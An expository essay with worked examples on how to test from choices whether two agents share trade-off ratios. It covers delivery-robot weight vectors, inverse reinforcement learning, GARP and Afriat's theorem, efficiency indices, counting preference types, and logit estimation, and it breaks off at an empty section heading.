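# How to test from behaviour whether two agents weigh their values alike

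## What it means for two agents to weigh values alike

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper or a piece of software. Agents usually care about several things, and most options give them more of one and less of another. Two agents can therefore want the same things but choose differently, because one will give up more of one thing to get the same amount of another. Testing whether they weigh their values alike means finding out from their behaviour whether they make these trade-offs at the same rates.

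Asking agents how they weigh their values is often no use, because they may not be able to say. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. Both of them could drive, but neither believed he could confidently write down how much each of these counts. They tried to infer the weights from driving behaviour instead. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, though economists have been inferring preferences from choices for much longer.

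### Two delivery robots

Suppose two robots, A and B, deliver parcels. Both count minutes saved as good and damage to parcels as bad. Minutes saved and units of damage are *features*, measurable respects in which outcomes are better or worse. Each robot has a *weight vector*, w, which lists how much each feature counts. A's is (1, −4) and B's is (1, −7), so both robots gain one point per minute saved, but A loses four points per unit of damage and B loses seven.

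Now each robot comes to a shortcut over rough ground that will do one unit of damage. The shortcut's score for a robot is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that robot gives it. The ordinary road saves nothing and does no damage, so it scores 0, and a robot takes the shortcut if it scores above 0.

| Minutes the shortcut saves | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6, takes it | +3, takes it |
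| 5 | +1, takes it | −2, refuses |
| 3 | −1, refuses | −4, refuses |

Whether two agents weigh values alike depends on their *trade-off ratios*, meaning how much of one feature each gives up for a unit of another. Suppose A gives up to 4 minutes to avoid a unit of damage, and B gives up to 7. If a shortcut saves exactly 4 minutes per unit of damage, A is indifferent between the two roads, so 4 is A's *indifference point*. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, defined it as the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another.

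A *reward function* assigns a number to each state the robot can be in, or to each action it can take there. For these robots, that number is the weighted sum of the features. The *environment* is everything about the task except the reward: the possible states, the available actions, how actions lead from one state to the next, and how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. A *policy* specifies the robot's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. At the rough ground, A's policy is to take any shortcut that saves more than 4 minutes per unit of damage.

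### Why only the ratio counts

Add a third robot, C, with weights (2, −8). It scores the ten-minute shortcut at 12 and the five-minute one at 2, exactly double A's scores. Doubling never turns a plus into a minus, so C takes every shortcut that A takes and refuses every one that A refuses. Multiplying all the weights by any positive number leaves the choices alone. (A negative number would reverse them.)

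It is therefore a mistake to compare weights one at a time. C's −8 looks harsher than B's −7, yet C will damage a parcel to save five minutes and B won't. Hicks and Allen worried about this mistake. They introduced the new term, which they admitted would be tiresome, because economists who spoke of the "marginal utility" of two goods kept slipping into discussing one good by itself.

The choice of units can mislead in a similar way. If time is measured in seconds, A's weights become (1/60, −4), but A's preferences are the same; the ratio is now 240 seconds per unit of damage, which is still 4 minutes. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car driver whose weight on efficiency is twice the weight on sustainability. A trip through the city centre scores −1.8 for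 efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights (2, 1) the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, the less efficient route, despite caring "twice as much" about efficiency. The motorway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, so a driver would reject it only with a weight ratio above about 2.7.

The overall scale of the weights makes no difference, so we can fix it by convention. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the weights add up to 1, so that (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1/3). In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) scale the weight vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction. With n features, either convention leaves n − 1 numbers to find, or one for the delivery robots.

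Comparing ratios also removes what looks like the hardest part of comparing two agents' values, which is finding out how strongly each of them feels, for example whether a unit of damage pains B more than it pains A. Choices can't reveal this. Hicks and Allen, following the economist Vilfredo Pareto, pointed out that one can number a person's successive positions, from worse to better, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and that any rising series fits the person's behaviour equally well. But a ratio such as four minutes per unit of damage means the same thing for a robot that cares intensely about parcels as for one that barely cares about anything.

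### What a single choice reveals

A tester who can't see the weights has to reason from choices. If an agent picks one option over another, and picks what it values more, then the chosen option scores at least as high as the rejected one. In symbols:

w · (features of chosen option − features of rejected option) ≥ 0

The dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The same inequality appears in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), where a user chooses between two paths for a robot and the robot uses the choice to narrow down the user's weights.

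The ten-minute shortcut has features (10, 1) and the rejected road has (0, 0), so choosing the shortcut implies that 10 × (weight on a minute) + 1 × (weight on damage) ≥ 0. On a graph with one weight along each axis, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the choice rules out all weights on one side of it. The drawing shows the quarter of the graph where the weight on minutes is positive and the weight on damage is negative. The dots mark the weights that the choice excludes.

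```
weight            weight on a minute
on       0                   1                   2
damage
   0  +-------------------+-------------------+
  -1  |.\
  -2  |...\
  -3  |.....\
  -4  |.......\           A
  -5  |.........\
  -6  |...........\
  -7  |.............\     B
  -8  |...............\                       C
  -9  |.................\
 -10  |...................\
```

What survives is a half-plane, and all three robots are in it. The tester has learned that the robot gives up at most 10 minutes per unit of damage, and that is all. (Strictly, the surviving half-plane also includes a perverse robot that enjoys damage and hates saving time. The tester needs some other choice, or an assumption about which features are good, to get rid of it.)

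A takes the five-minute shortcut, so A's ratio is at most 5. B refuses it but took the ten-minute shortcut, so B's ratio is between 5 and 10. B's weights therefore lie in a wedge between two lines through the origin.

These choices almost show that the two robots differ, but the inequalities allow for ties. Both robots could have a ratio of exactly 5, be indifferent to the five-minute shortcut, and have chosen differently by chance. A tester can rule this out by requiring a strict inequality. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a tolerance of 0.0001 when it solves for weights that fit a set of noiseless preferences. Alternatively, the tester can offer a shortcut that saves six minutes, which A takes and B refuses. B would have accepted it if its ratio were 5.

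With more than two features, one inequality usually involves several weights and constrains any single ratio only weakly. If the parcels also differ in how much noise the robot makes on the way, a refusal might be due to the noise. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* restricts its comparisons to pairs of options that differ in at most two features, so the other weights drop out of the sum.

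A best guess at the weights is a poor substitute for the range of weights that the choices allow. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that when a learner averages over all the weight vectors still possible, the average can point in exactly the right direction after a single answer while the learner remains very uncertain. If a tester has only seen A and B take the ten-minute shortcut, the tester might put both ratios at 5, the middle of the range from 0 to 10, and report a perfect match that comes entirely from the guessing rule.

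All of this assumes that an agent reliably picks what it values more. Real agents sometimes pick what they value less, so a choice makes some weights less likely without ruling any out.

### Acting alike and weighing alike

"The two robots have the same values" can mean at least three things:

- They made the same choices in the situations somebody observed.
- They would make the same choices in every situation of some stated class.
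- They have the same trade-off ratios.

People easily confuse these meanings, and the delivery robots show why they shouldn't. Suppose a week's records contain only ten-minute shortcuts, and A and B took every one. Their observed behaviour is identical, but their ratios are 4 and 7. A thousand more ten-minute shortcuts wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would give the same inequality.

Whether two agents agree across a class of options depends on which options the class contains. A and B disagree only about shortcuts that save between 4 and 7 minutes per unit of damage. If the class contains only shortcuts that save at least ten, they would agree on all of them, including the ones nobody has observed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build this dependence into their definition, under which two ways of scoring options are equivalent *over a set of options* if they rank that set in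 the same order. They may not be equivalent over a larger set.

Two agents can agree on every offer in a large class and still weigh their values differently. Suppose two new robots have ratios of 4.2 and 4.8, and the class contains every shortcut that does one unit of damage and saves a whole number of minutes. Both robots refuse at 4 minutes and accept at 5, so they agree on the entire class. A shortcut that saves 9 minutes for two units of damage separates them, because the first robot scores it at +0.6 and the second at −0.6. Agreement across a class guarantees equal ratios only if, for any two ratios the robots might have, the class includes an offer whose minutes saved per unit of damage fall between them. The tester has to decide whether a gap between 4.2 and 4.8 matters.

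Much of the computer science literature is about getting good behaviour, which doesn't require equal ratios. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) calls a robot aligned with a human in a given environment if, from every state, the robot's policy does as well by the human's reward function as the best policy could, or falls short by no more than a set amount. By that definition, B is perfectly aligned with A in a town where every shortcut saves ten minutes. If both move, unchanged, to a town where shortcuts save five, B loses a point by A's reckoning each time it refuses one. Brown and colleagues point out that a difference between two reward functions doesn't by itself imply misalignment, since infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best policy. They also consider the more demanding case of alignment across a family of environments with different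 actions and consequences.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy that collects nearly the same average total of each feature as the expert does, with later amounts discounted. If two policies collect the same totals, every weight vector, including the expert's unknown one, gives them the same score. So the algorithm can perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's weights, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover them. That is enough for somebody who wants a car to drive well on the road where the expert drove, but not for somebody who wants to know what the car will do on a different road.

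Inferring from equal ratios that two robots will act alike is safer than the reverse, but it can still be wrong. Robots with equal ratios will act alike if they also have the same information and options, choose reliably, and break ties the same way.

### What the weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum is a convenient way to describe an agent, and Shi and Knox acknowledge that their half-plane geometry only makes sense with one. Using a weighted sum commits the tester to two substantial assumptions.

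One assumption is that both agents have the same features. Brown and colleagues call this, together with linearity, their biggest assumption. If "damage" means crushed contents to A and any dent in the box to B, then the figures 4 and 7 apply to different things, and comparing them is meaningless. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues likewise assume that all their agents understand each value in roughly the same way. They concede that this can fail, since fairness, for instance, may mean balanced give and take to one agent and an equal division of work to another. They think shared meanings are realistic in some settings, such as medicine, where people have largely agreed on what terms like autonomy mean.

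The other is that the rate of exchange is constant. Hicks and Allen treat this as an extreme case, perfect substitutes. They expected that the more of one good a person has given up for another, the more of the other it takes to compensate for the next unit. Suppose both robots follow this pattern, and would accept the first unit of damage to a parcel for 4 minutes but want 7 for the second. A tester who watches one robot with intact parcels and the other with parcels already dented will record ratios of 4 and 7 and conclude that two identical robots have different values.

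A standard repair is to build the curve into the features. If the tester counts "first unit of damage" and "further units of damage" as separate features, the weighted sum works again. Brown and colleagues stress that features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the situation, so linearity is less restrictive than it sounds. I find this only half reassuring, because the tester has to know which features to add, and each one brings another ratio to estimate.

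That repair does not work for an absolute prohibition. Suppose a robot refuses to injure a person no matter how many minutes it would save. No finite weight can represent this rule, because with any finite weight, saving enough minutes would outweigh an injury. In practice, a large weight can look like a prohibition. If no delivery ever saves more than an hour, a robot that gains one point per minute saved and loses 61 points for an injury will never choose a certain injury. But if the injury is only a risk and the robot multiplies the weight by the probability, a 1-in-10,000 chance of injury lowers its score by 0.0061 points. It will take that risk to save half a second, while a robot with a true prohibition would not.

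Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which representing an agent's preferences requires a reward with two strictly ordered components rather than a single number. Such an agent compares options on the first component, such as injuries, and uses the second only to break ties.

Whether any sensible agent is like this is disputed. The essay *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* argues that a prohibition that tolerates no risk forbids everything, since every act carries some risk, while one that applies only when harm is certain never applies. A threshold between the two avoids both results, but behaviour that jumps at a threshold doesn't have a constant rate of exchange either.

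Designers write prohibitions into real systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude language models. Most of the document concerns factors for the model to weigh against each other, but it also lists "hard constraints", things the model should never do. If a model keeps to such a constraint, a tester will never reach an indifference point, however much they offer on the other side. Two models with the same constraint agree about it, but the tester has no ratio to compare.

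## Testing observed choices for a single set of preferences

A weighted sum assumes a constant rate of exchange, which many agents don't have. Economists can avoid this assumption by testing whether any *utility function* could have produced a record of choices. A utility function gives every bundle of goods a number, with higher numbers for better bundles, so the rate at which an agent swaps one good for another can vary from bundle to bundle. The test is so permissive that two agents who value things very differently can easily pass it.

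### What a purchase reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson began this line of work with *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Suppose a shopper buys one bundle when another would have cost no more. Economists then call the chosen bundle *directly revealed preferred* to the other. If the shopper bought q at prices p, this means that

p · q ≥ p · q′

where q′ is the bundle left on the shelf. If q′ would have cost less than q, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought q′ and spent the change on more of something.

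Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a shopper who picks q when q′ is affordable never picks q′ when q is affordable. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes how later economists refined this axiom, which covers only direct comparisons. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of choices, so that a shopper who prefers q to q′ and q′ to q″ must also prefer q to q″. His version didn't allow a shopper to be indifferent between two bundles on the same budget line. Hal Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) allowed this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, if a chain of choices leads from q to q′, then q can't have been cheaper than q′ when the shopper bought q′.

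GARP matters because of a theorem that goes back to *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a working paper published as a journal article in 1967. In the theorem's modern form, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing utility function fits every purchase in it. "Increasing" means that more of any good is better. Without that condition, some utility function would fit any record, since a shopper who is indifferent to everything could have bought anything. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) credits Afriat with the first necessary and sufficient conditions on a finite set of purchases.

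There is an equivalent condition that a computer can check by linear programming. It requires a number U and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

U(t) − U(s) ≤ λ(s) × (p(s) · q(t) − p(s) · q(s))

Here U is the utility of a purchase and λ is roughly how much utility an extra unit of money would have added at the time. If the numbers exist, the tester can use them to construct a utility function that fits the data.

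### Pooling the choices of two agents

The theorem doesn't require all the purchases to come from one shopper, so a tester can pool two agents' purchases into one record and check whether a single utility function could produce them all. It makes sense to check each agent's record separately first, because if either one violates GARP, the pooled record will too.

Suppose two agents each have 10 to spend on rice and beans. Agent 1 pays 1 per unit of rice and 2 per unit of beans, and Agent 2 pays 2 for rice and 1 for beans. In both cases in the table, each agent spends all 10.

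| Case | Purchase | Cost at Agent 1's prices | Cost at Agent 2's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Agent 1 buys 2 rice, 4 beans | 10 | 8 |
| Conflict | Agent 2 buys 4 rice, 2 beans | 8 | 10 |
| No conflict | Agent 1 buys 6 rice, 2 beans | 10 | 14 |
| No conflict | Agent 2 buys 2 rice, 6 beans | 14 | 10 |

In the conflict case, Agent 1 could have bought Agent 2's bundle for 8, so any increasing utility function that fits Agent 1 must score (2, 4) above (4, 2). Agent 2 could also have bought Agent 1's bundle for 8, so any function that fits Agent 2 must score (4, 2) above (2, 4). No function can do both, so the two agents don't share a utility function of any shape, provided that neither made a mistake.

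The agents in the other case look even less alike, with three times as much rice as beans in one basket and the reverse in the other. Yet neither could afford the other's bundle, so neither choice shows which of the two bundles that agent prefers. A single utility function fits both choices if it scores every bundle by its cost at Agent 1's prices or at Agent 2's prices, whichever is lower. Agent 1's bundle scores 10, and nothing else Agent 1 could afford scores more, because it would cost at most 10 at Agent 1's prices. The same reasoning applies to Agent 2. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore have made these purchases simply because they faced different prices.

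But two agents with different preferences could also have made these choices. Suppose Agent 1 always spends 60% of the money on rice and Agent 2 always spends 40% (economists call these Cobb–Douglas preferences). They would choose exactly the baskets (6, 2) and (2, 6). If both held five units of each good, Agent 1 would trade beans for a little more rice at a rate of 1.5 units of beans per unit of rice, and Agent 2 at a rate of two-thirds of a unit. Agent 1's rate is 2.25 times Agent 2's.

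The pooled test checks whether at least one utility function fits both agents' choices. A pass doesn't show that either agent has that function. Crawford and De Rock point out that many kinds of preferences usually fit the same data. Data on more purchases narrow the range of possible preferences, but they determine an agent's indifference curves uniquely only in the limit, when they cover prices and quantities completely.

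### Why budgets have to cross

A pass is meaningless if both agents faced the same prices, because they would pass whatever they chose. Suppose two people go to the same shop on the same day, and one buys only meat while the other buys only vegetables. If they spent the same amount, their choices are consistent with GARP because they may have been indifferent between the two baskets. If one spent more, that person could have afforded the other's basket, but the other couldn't have afforded theirs, so there is no contradiction. The same is true for any number of shoppers facing the same prices.

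Two purchases can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross, so that each agent can afford some things the other can't, and each agent chooses from the part of their line that the other could also afford. The two cases above have the same pair of budgets, but the conflict case fails the test because both agents choose from that part of their lines, and the other case passes because they don't both do so.

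A tester can therefore use crossing budgets and still miss a large difference. If the agents who spend 60% and 40% on rice both shop at both sets of prices, this adds two baskets, (3, 4) for Agent 1 and (4, 3) for Agent 2, but the pooled record still passes because the prices are too extreme. When rice costs twice as much as beans, even the agent who prefers rice buys less of it than the other agent buys at the opposite prices, and cannot afford the other agent's basket.

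Milder prices work better. If Agent 1 pays 1.2 for rice and 1 for beans, and Agent 2 pays 1 for rice and 1.2 for beans, Agent 1 buys (5, 4) and Agent 2 buys (4, 5). Each spent 10 but could have bought the other's basket for 9.8, so the pooled record fails the test. With mirrored prices like these, the test detects the difference between the agents as long as the premium on each one's favourite good is below 50%, but misses it when the premium is larger. The tester also has to put the premium on the right good for each agent, which requires some prior idea of how the two might differ.

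### Near-violations

People make mistakes, and under GARP a contradiction over a penny counts the same as one over half a budget. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of severity, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. It treats a bundle as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the record satisfies GARP, so an index of 1 means no violation. Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, interpret the shortfall from 1 as the share of income a person is willing to waste by behaving irrationally.

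The pooled record in the conflict case has an index of 0.8, because each agent could have bought the other's basket for 8 out of 10. A cutoff that sensibly allows for one person's mistakes can hide a real difference between two people. The milder-price example has an index of 0.98, so a researcher who counts anything above 0.95 as consistent would accept it, even though the two agents' trade-off ratios differ by a factor of more than two. With one purchase from each of these agents, no prices or incomes can bring the pooled index below about 0.98.

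Castillo and Freer's remedy is to compare the pooled record with the separate ones. They call two people *revealed different* if

(1 − pooled index) − the larger of the two people's own (1 − index) > ε

where ε is a tolerance. In the conflict case each agent's own index is 1, so the left side is 0.2. If one of the agents already had an index of 0.8 alone, the pooled 0.8 would no longer count as evidence of a difference.

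The choice of ε is awkward. Adding purchases to a record can lower the index but never raise it, so two people with identical preferences and the occasional lapse may well score lower together than either does alone. Castillo and Freer prove that some ε always prevents such false alarms. However, its size depends on how irrational each person would look across every possible set of budgets, and nobody observes that. A tester can get a rough idea by splitting one person's choices into halves and pooling those, to see how much the index falls when the preferences really are the same. (Statistical models of noisy choice estimate the error rate directly, at the cost of assuming more about how people err.)

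### Andreoni and Miller's giving experiment

Revealed preference tests can cover more than groceries. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people trade off their own money against other people's money consistently. They gave 176 subjects a series of decisions about how to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous person. The number of tokens and their value to each person varied, so giving the other person a dollar cost the subject more in some decisions than in others. The subject's own money and the other person's money take the place of rice and beans. Researchers have since tried this setup on language models.

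Eighteen of the subjects violated GARP, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. By that looser standard, over 98% behaved as if they were maximising some utility function, but the functions were very different. About 23% of the subjects always kept everything, 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave all the tokens to whichever of the two people would earn more from them. The rest didn't fit any of these patterns exactly.

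Andreoni and Miller tested subjects one at a time, but their design also works for comparing two people. Suppose a selfish subject and one who always equalises each divide 60 tokens with a recipient. If a token is worth 2 points when kept and 1 when passed on, the selfish subject takes 120 points and leaves the recipient none, written (120, 0), while the equaliser chooses (40, 40). If the values are reversed, the selfish subject chooses (60, 0) and the equaliser chooses (40, 40) again.

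The two subjects pass the test on either decision alone, although they clearly chose differently, because they faced the same budget and might have been indifferent between the two choices. They fail when both decisions are tested together. When giving was cheap, the selfish subject chose (60, 0) although (40, 40) was available for the same 60 tokens. When giving was expensive, the equaliser chose (40, 40) although (60, 0) would have used only 30 tokens. The test would have found no contradiction if the tester had recorded only the selfish subject's choice when giving was expensive and the equaliser's when it was cheap.

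GARP tests whether each person's own choices are consistent, so a high pass rate in a population is no evidence that people agree with each other. All 176 subjects could have satisfied it perfectly without sharing any values.

### How easily random choices pass

Stephen Bronars, in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987), proposed a way to check whether a pass is informative. The tester keeps the budgets but replaces the agents with simulated ones who choose at random, and counts how often the simulated choices violate GARP. If they rarely do, a pass by the real agents is weak evidence that a single set of preferences produced their choices.

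If each agent picks a random point on its budget line in the rice and beans example, with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), each agent's choice is affordable for the other a third of the time. A violation requires both, so it happens in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases, and random choosers pass about 89% of the time. The milder prices raise the violation rate to about 21%. With two goods and one choice from each agent, no pair of budgets can raise it above 25%, so a tester needs many choices.

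In *How Demanding is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011), Crawford and Timothy Beatty account for this concern in the score. They note that a pass could be strong support for the theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. To tell these apart, they use a measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, which takes 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure and subtracts the share of all possible choices that would have passed. The baskets (6, 2) and (2, 6) pass, but so would 8/9 of all possible choices, so they score only 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11.

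Bronars' check works well for testing whether one person is rational, as it was designed to do, but less well for comparing two people. Random choosers contradict themselves, so with enough budgets they fail even before their choices are pooled. Two agents who are each consistent but have different preferences can pass a pooled test that nearly all random choosers would fail. A tester comparing two agents would do better to simulate pairs of consistent agents whose trade-off ratios differ by an amount that matters, and count how often their pooled choices fail the test.

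### How many kinds of preferences there are

In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) pooled data on 500 Danish households' purchases of different kinds of milk, with one observation per household. They looked for the smallest number of groups, or types, such that one utility function could account for every choice within a group. No single utility function could account for more than about two-thirds of the households, but four or five types were enough to account for all of them.

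The number of groups, which Crawford and Pendakur themselves called remarkably small, is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The method puts households in the same group whenever their choices don't conflict, even when their budgets made a conflict impossible. Each household's record also contains only one purchase, so it has no chains of its own, which makes conflicts rarer still.

Castillo and Freer's data show how much the estimated number of types can depend on the method as well as on people's preferences. In an earlier experiment, 1,182 Dutch people had each made 25 choices between two risky assets under randomly generated budgets. When Castillo and Freer treated all 29,550 choices as if each came from a different person, Crawford and Pendakur's method needed only 11 types. Nearly 40% of these people had an efficiency index below 0.9 on their own choices, so the method was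 evidently grouping together choices that were compatible only because the budgets didn't test whether they conflicted. When they kept each person's 25 choices together and used their own definition of a difference, Castillo and Freer found 131 types. Part of the gap comes from the change in definition, and because the tolerance was small, some of the 131 types may reflect mistakes rather than preferences.

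In *What Types are There?*, Cosaert (2019) treats counting types as a map-colouring problem, as do Castillo and Freer. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people who conflict. The number of types is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. Someone who conflicts with nobody can take any colour, so two people who don't conflict may still be assigned to different types.

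Comparing people only in pairs misses some conflicts altogether. Suppose three shoppers each spend 5 on three goods.

| Shopper | Prices | Basket | Cost of Ana's basket | Cost of Ben's basket | Cost of Cleo's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Ana could have afforded Ben's basket, but Ben couldn't have afforded Ana's, so those two don't conflict. The same is true of Ben and Cleo, and of Cleo and Ana. But the three can't all share a utility function, because it would have to score Ana's basket above Ben's, Ben's above Cleo's and Cleo's above Ana's. At least one of them has different preferences, though we can't tell which from the data. A map with lines only between conflicting pairs would wrongly put all three in one type.

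Seror (2025), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, found that such hidden conflicts are common in real purchases. He used 26 months of grocery records from 480 American households, covering 379 categories of food. He repeatedly drew a sample of each household's purchases, sorted the households into groups whose pooled purchases satisfied GARP, and counted how often each pair ended up in the same group. The average probability of compatibility was 0.99 when he compared households two at a time, but 0.37 when he also required compatibility with everyone else in the group.

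Seror found the same pattern among 686 people choosing between lotteries, using a condition similar to GARP for risky choices. The gap between pairwise and group compatibility was 0.38 with one choice per person and 0.94 with ten. A tester comparing two agents can therefore learn something from the choices of others, and much more from extra choices by the two agents.

These figures describe populations, though, and don't measure how far apart any two agents are. How often a particular pair lands in the same group depends materially on the procedure for forming groups. Seror says that quoting such a number as the distance between two households isn't defensible. He adds that economists who want to know how much consumers differ have mostly turned to models that assume a particular form for preferences, where they can read the difference off the estimated parameters.

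## Estimating and comparing weights when choices are noisy

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the most common of these models, *random utility*, in 1927 to explain how people choose between pairs of stimuli. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) credits the economist Daniel McFadden with extending the idea in 1974 to choices among any number of options. In this model, an option's value to an agent is the sum of a part the tester can explain, such as the weighted sum of its features, and a random part the tester can't. The agent picks the option with the highest total, which is usually but not always the one with the highest weighted sum.

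An agent whose choices look noisy may not be random. Hensher and colleagues point out that consumers' choices would look random to a researcher even if they were deterministic, because no researcher can identify everything that drives those choices. A delivery robot might avoid rough ground whenever it rains, and a tester who doesn't record the weather will see the variation as noise.

### The logit model

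Testers often assume that the random parts follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because this leads to a simple formula called the logit model:

P(choose option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · Δ))

Here Δ is the features of option 1 minus those of option 2, exp(x) means e to the power x, and β is the agent's *choice consistency*. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the option with the higher weighted sum.

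Robot A has weights (1, −4), so the five-minute shortcut from the earlier example scores 1 point more than the ordinary road. A takes the shortcut 73% of the time if β = 1, and 62% of the time if β = 0.5. A four-minute shortcut scores the same as the road, so A takes it half the time whatever β is, and A's indifference point is still 4 minutes per unit of damage.

The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the probability of choosing option 1 divided by the probability of choosing option 2. The logarithm of the odds is β w · Δ, so each feature adds to it in proportion to its weight. *Week 4*, a set of econometrics lecture notes, gives the example of a commuter choosing between a car and a bus. The log odds of driving are a constant plus one coefficient times the difference in travel time plus another times the difference in cost. The constant covers any liking for cars unrelated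 to time or cost.

### Fitting the weights

To fit the model by *maximum likelihood*, the tester looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose A gets ten offers of a five-minute shortcut and ten of a three-minute one, each doing one unit of damage, and takes seven of the five-minute shortcuts and three of the three-minute ones. With two different offers and two unknown coefficients, the best fit matches these rates exactly. The log odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the five-minute shortcut and −0.85 for the three-minute one, so

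5 × (coefficient on minutes) + (coefficient on damage) = 0.85

3 × (coefficient on minutes) + (coefficient on damage) = −0.85

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a weight of 0.85 for minutes, and then −3.39 for damage. The trade-off ratio is 3.39/0.85, or 4.0, which is the correct value. With more kinds of offer, usually no weights fit all the choices exactly, so software such as the R package *mlogit* (Croissant, 2020) finds the weights that fit best overall.

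A sensible-looking estimate can come from very little information. Bierlaire, in *Testing*, compares the fitted model with one that gives every option the same probability. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the data). If the agent were choosing at random, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. For A's twenty choices the statistic is 3.3, below the usual 5% cutoff of 6.0 for two coefficients. The estimate was right, but twenty choices are too few to show that A wasn't choosing at random.

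A Bayesian tester keeps a probability for every candidate weight vector instead of picking the best one. After each choice, the tester multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that an agent with those weights would have made that choice, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be A or B, where B has weights (1, −7) and both have β = 1. The robot refuses the five-minute shortcut. A would refuse 27% of the time and B 88% of the time, so the probability that the robot is B rises from 50% to 77%. A second refusal raises it to 91%. If agents never made mistakes, a single refusal would have ruled A out.

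The resulting probabilities, called the *posterior*, show how uncertain the tester should be about each weight and ratio. They depend on the starting probabilities, especially when the tester has seen few choices.

### Why noisy agents seem to care less

The choices reveal only the product βw, because doubling β and halving all the weights would leave every probability the same. The coefficients that software reports are therefore the weights multiplied by an unknown β, which makes it easy to misread a comparison between two agents.

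| Robot | β | Coefficients (βw) | Takes the five-minute shortcut | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, −4) | 73% | 4 |
| A, noisier | 0.5 | (0.5, −2) | 62% | 4 |
| B | 1 | (1, −7) | 12% | 7 |
| B, noisier | 0.5 | (0.5, −3.5) | 27% | 7 |

The raw coefficients make the noisier version of A seem to care half as much about damage as the consistent version, although their trade-offs are the same. The noisier version of B, with a coefficient of −3.5, seems to care less about damage than the consistent version of A, with −4, but it gives up more minutes to avoid the same damage. The tester should compare ratios or indifference points, not raw coefficients, because β cancels out in them.

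Comparing acceptance rates on a single offer is no safer. At β = 1, A takes the ten-minute shortcut 99.8% of the time, and B would also take it 99.8% of the time if its β were 2.

The sociologist Paul Allison gave a related warning in 1999, which Kuha and Mills quote. If unmeasured influences vary more in one group than in another, the groups' coefficients can differ even when the measured influences have the same effects. Williams's *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* reproduces Allison's example, which predicts when male and female biochemists became associate professors. The coefficient on duration was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, or 0.74 times as large. Time might have mattered less for women's promotions. But the women's intercept was also smaller in magnitude, at 0.76 times the men's, and a difference in how much unmeasured influences vary would by itself shrink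 every coefficient by a similar factor.

Allison proposed a test that adjusts for differences in noise between groups by assuming that at least one variable has the same effect in both. That assumption can be hard to defend when the question is whether two agents have the same weights. Suppose the ratio of the weight on damage to the weight on minutes is 4 for A and 7 for B. If we assume that they care equally about minutes, we conclude that B cares more about damage, but the same ratios imply that B cares less about minutes if we assume that they care equally about damage.

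The raw coefficients predict how often an agent will take a given shortcut, which the ratio can't do alone. A tester who wants to know how many parcels a robot will damage should therefore estimate β w as well as the ratio.

The same ambiguity affects models of whole populations. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variation in people's weights arises because some people choose more randomly than others. The paper develops a model that allows for both kinds of variation. Davis, Burton and Kragt relay a warning from Hess and Rose (2012) that even such a model may fail to separate the two.

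### Testing for proportional weights

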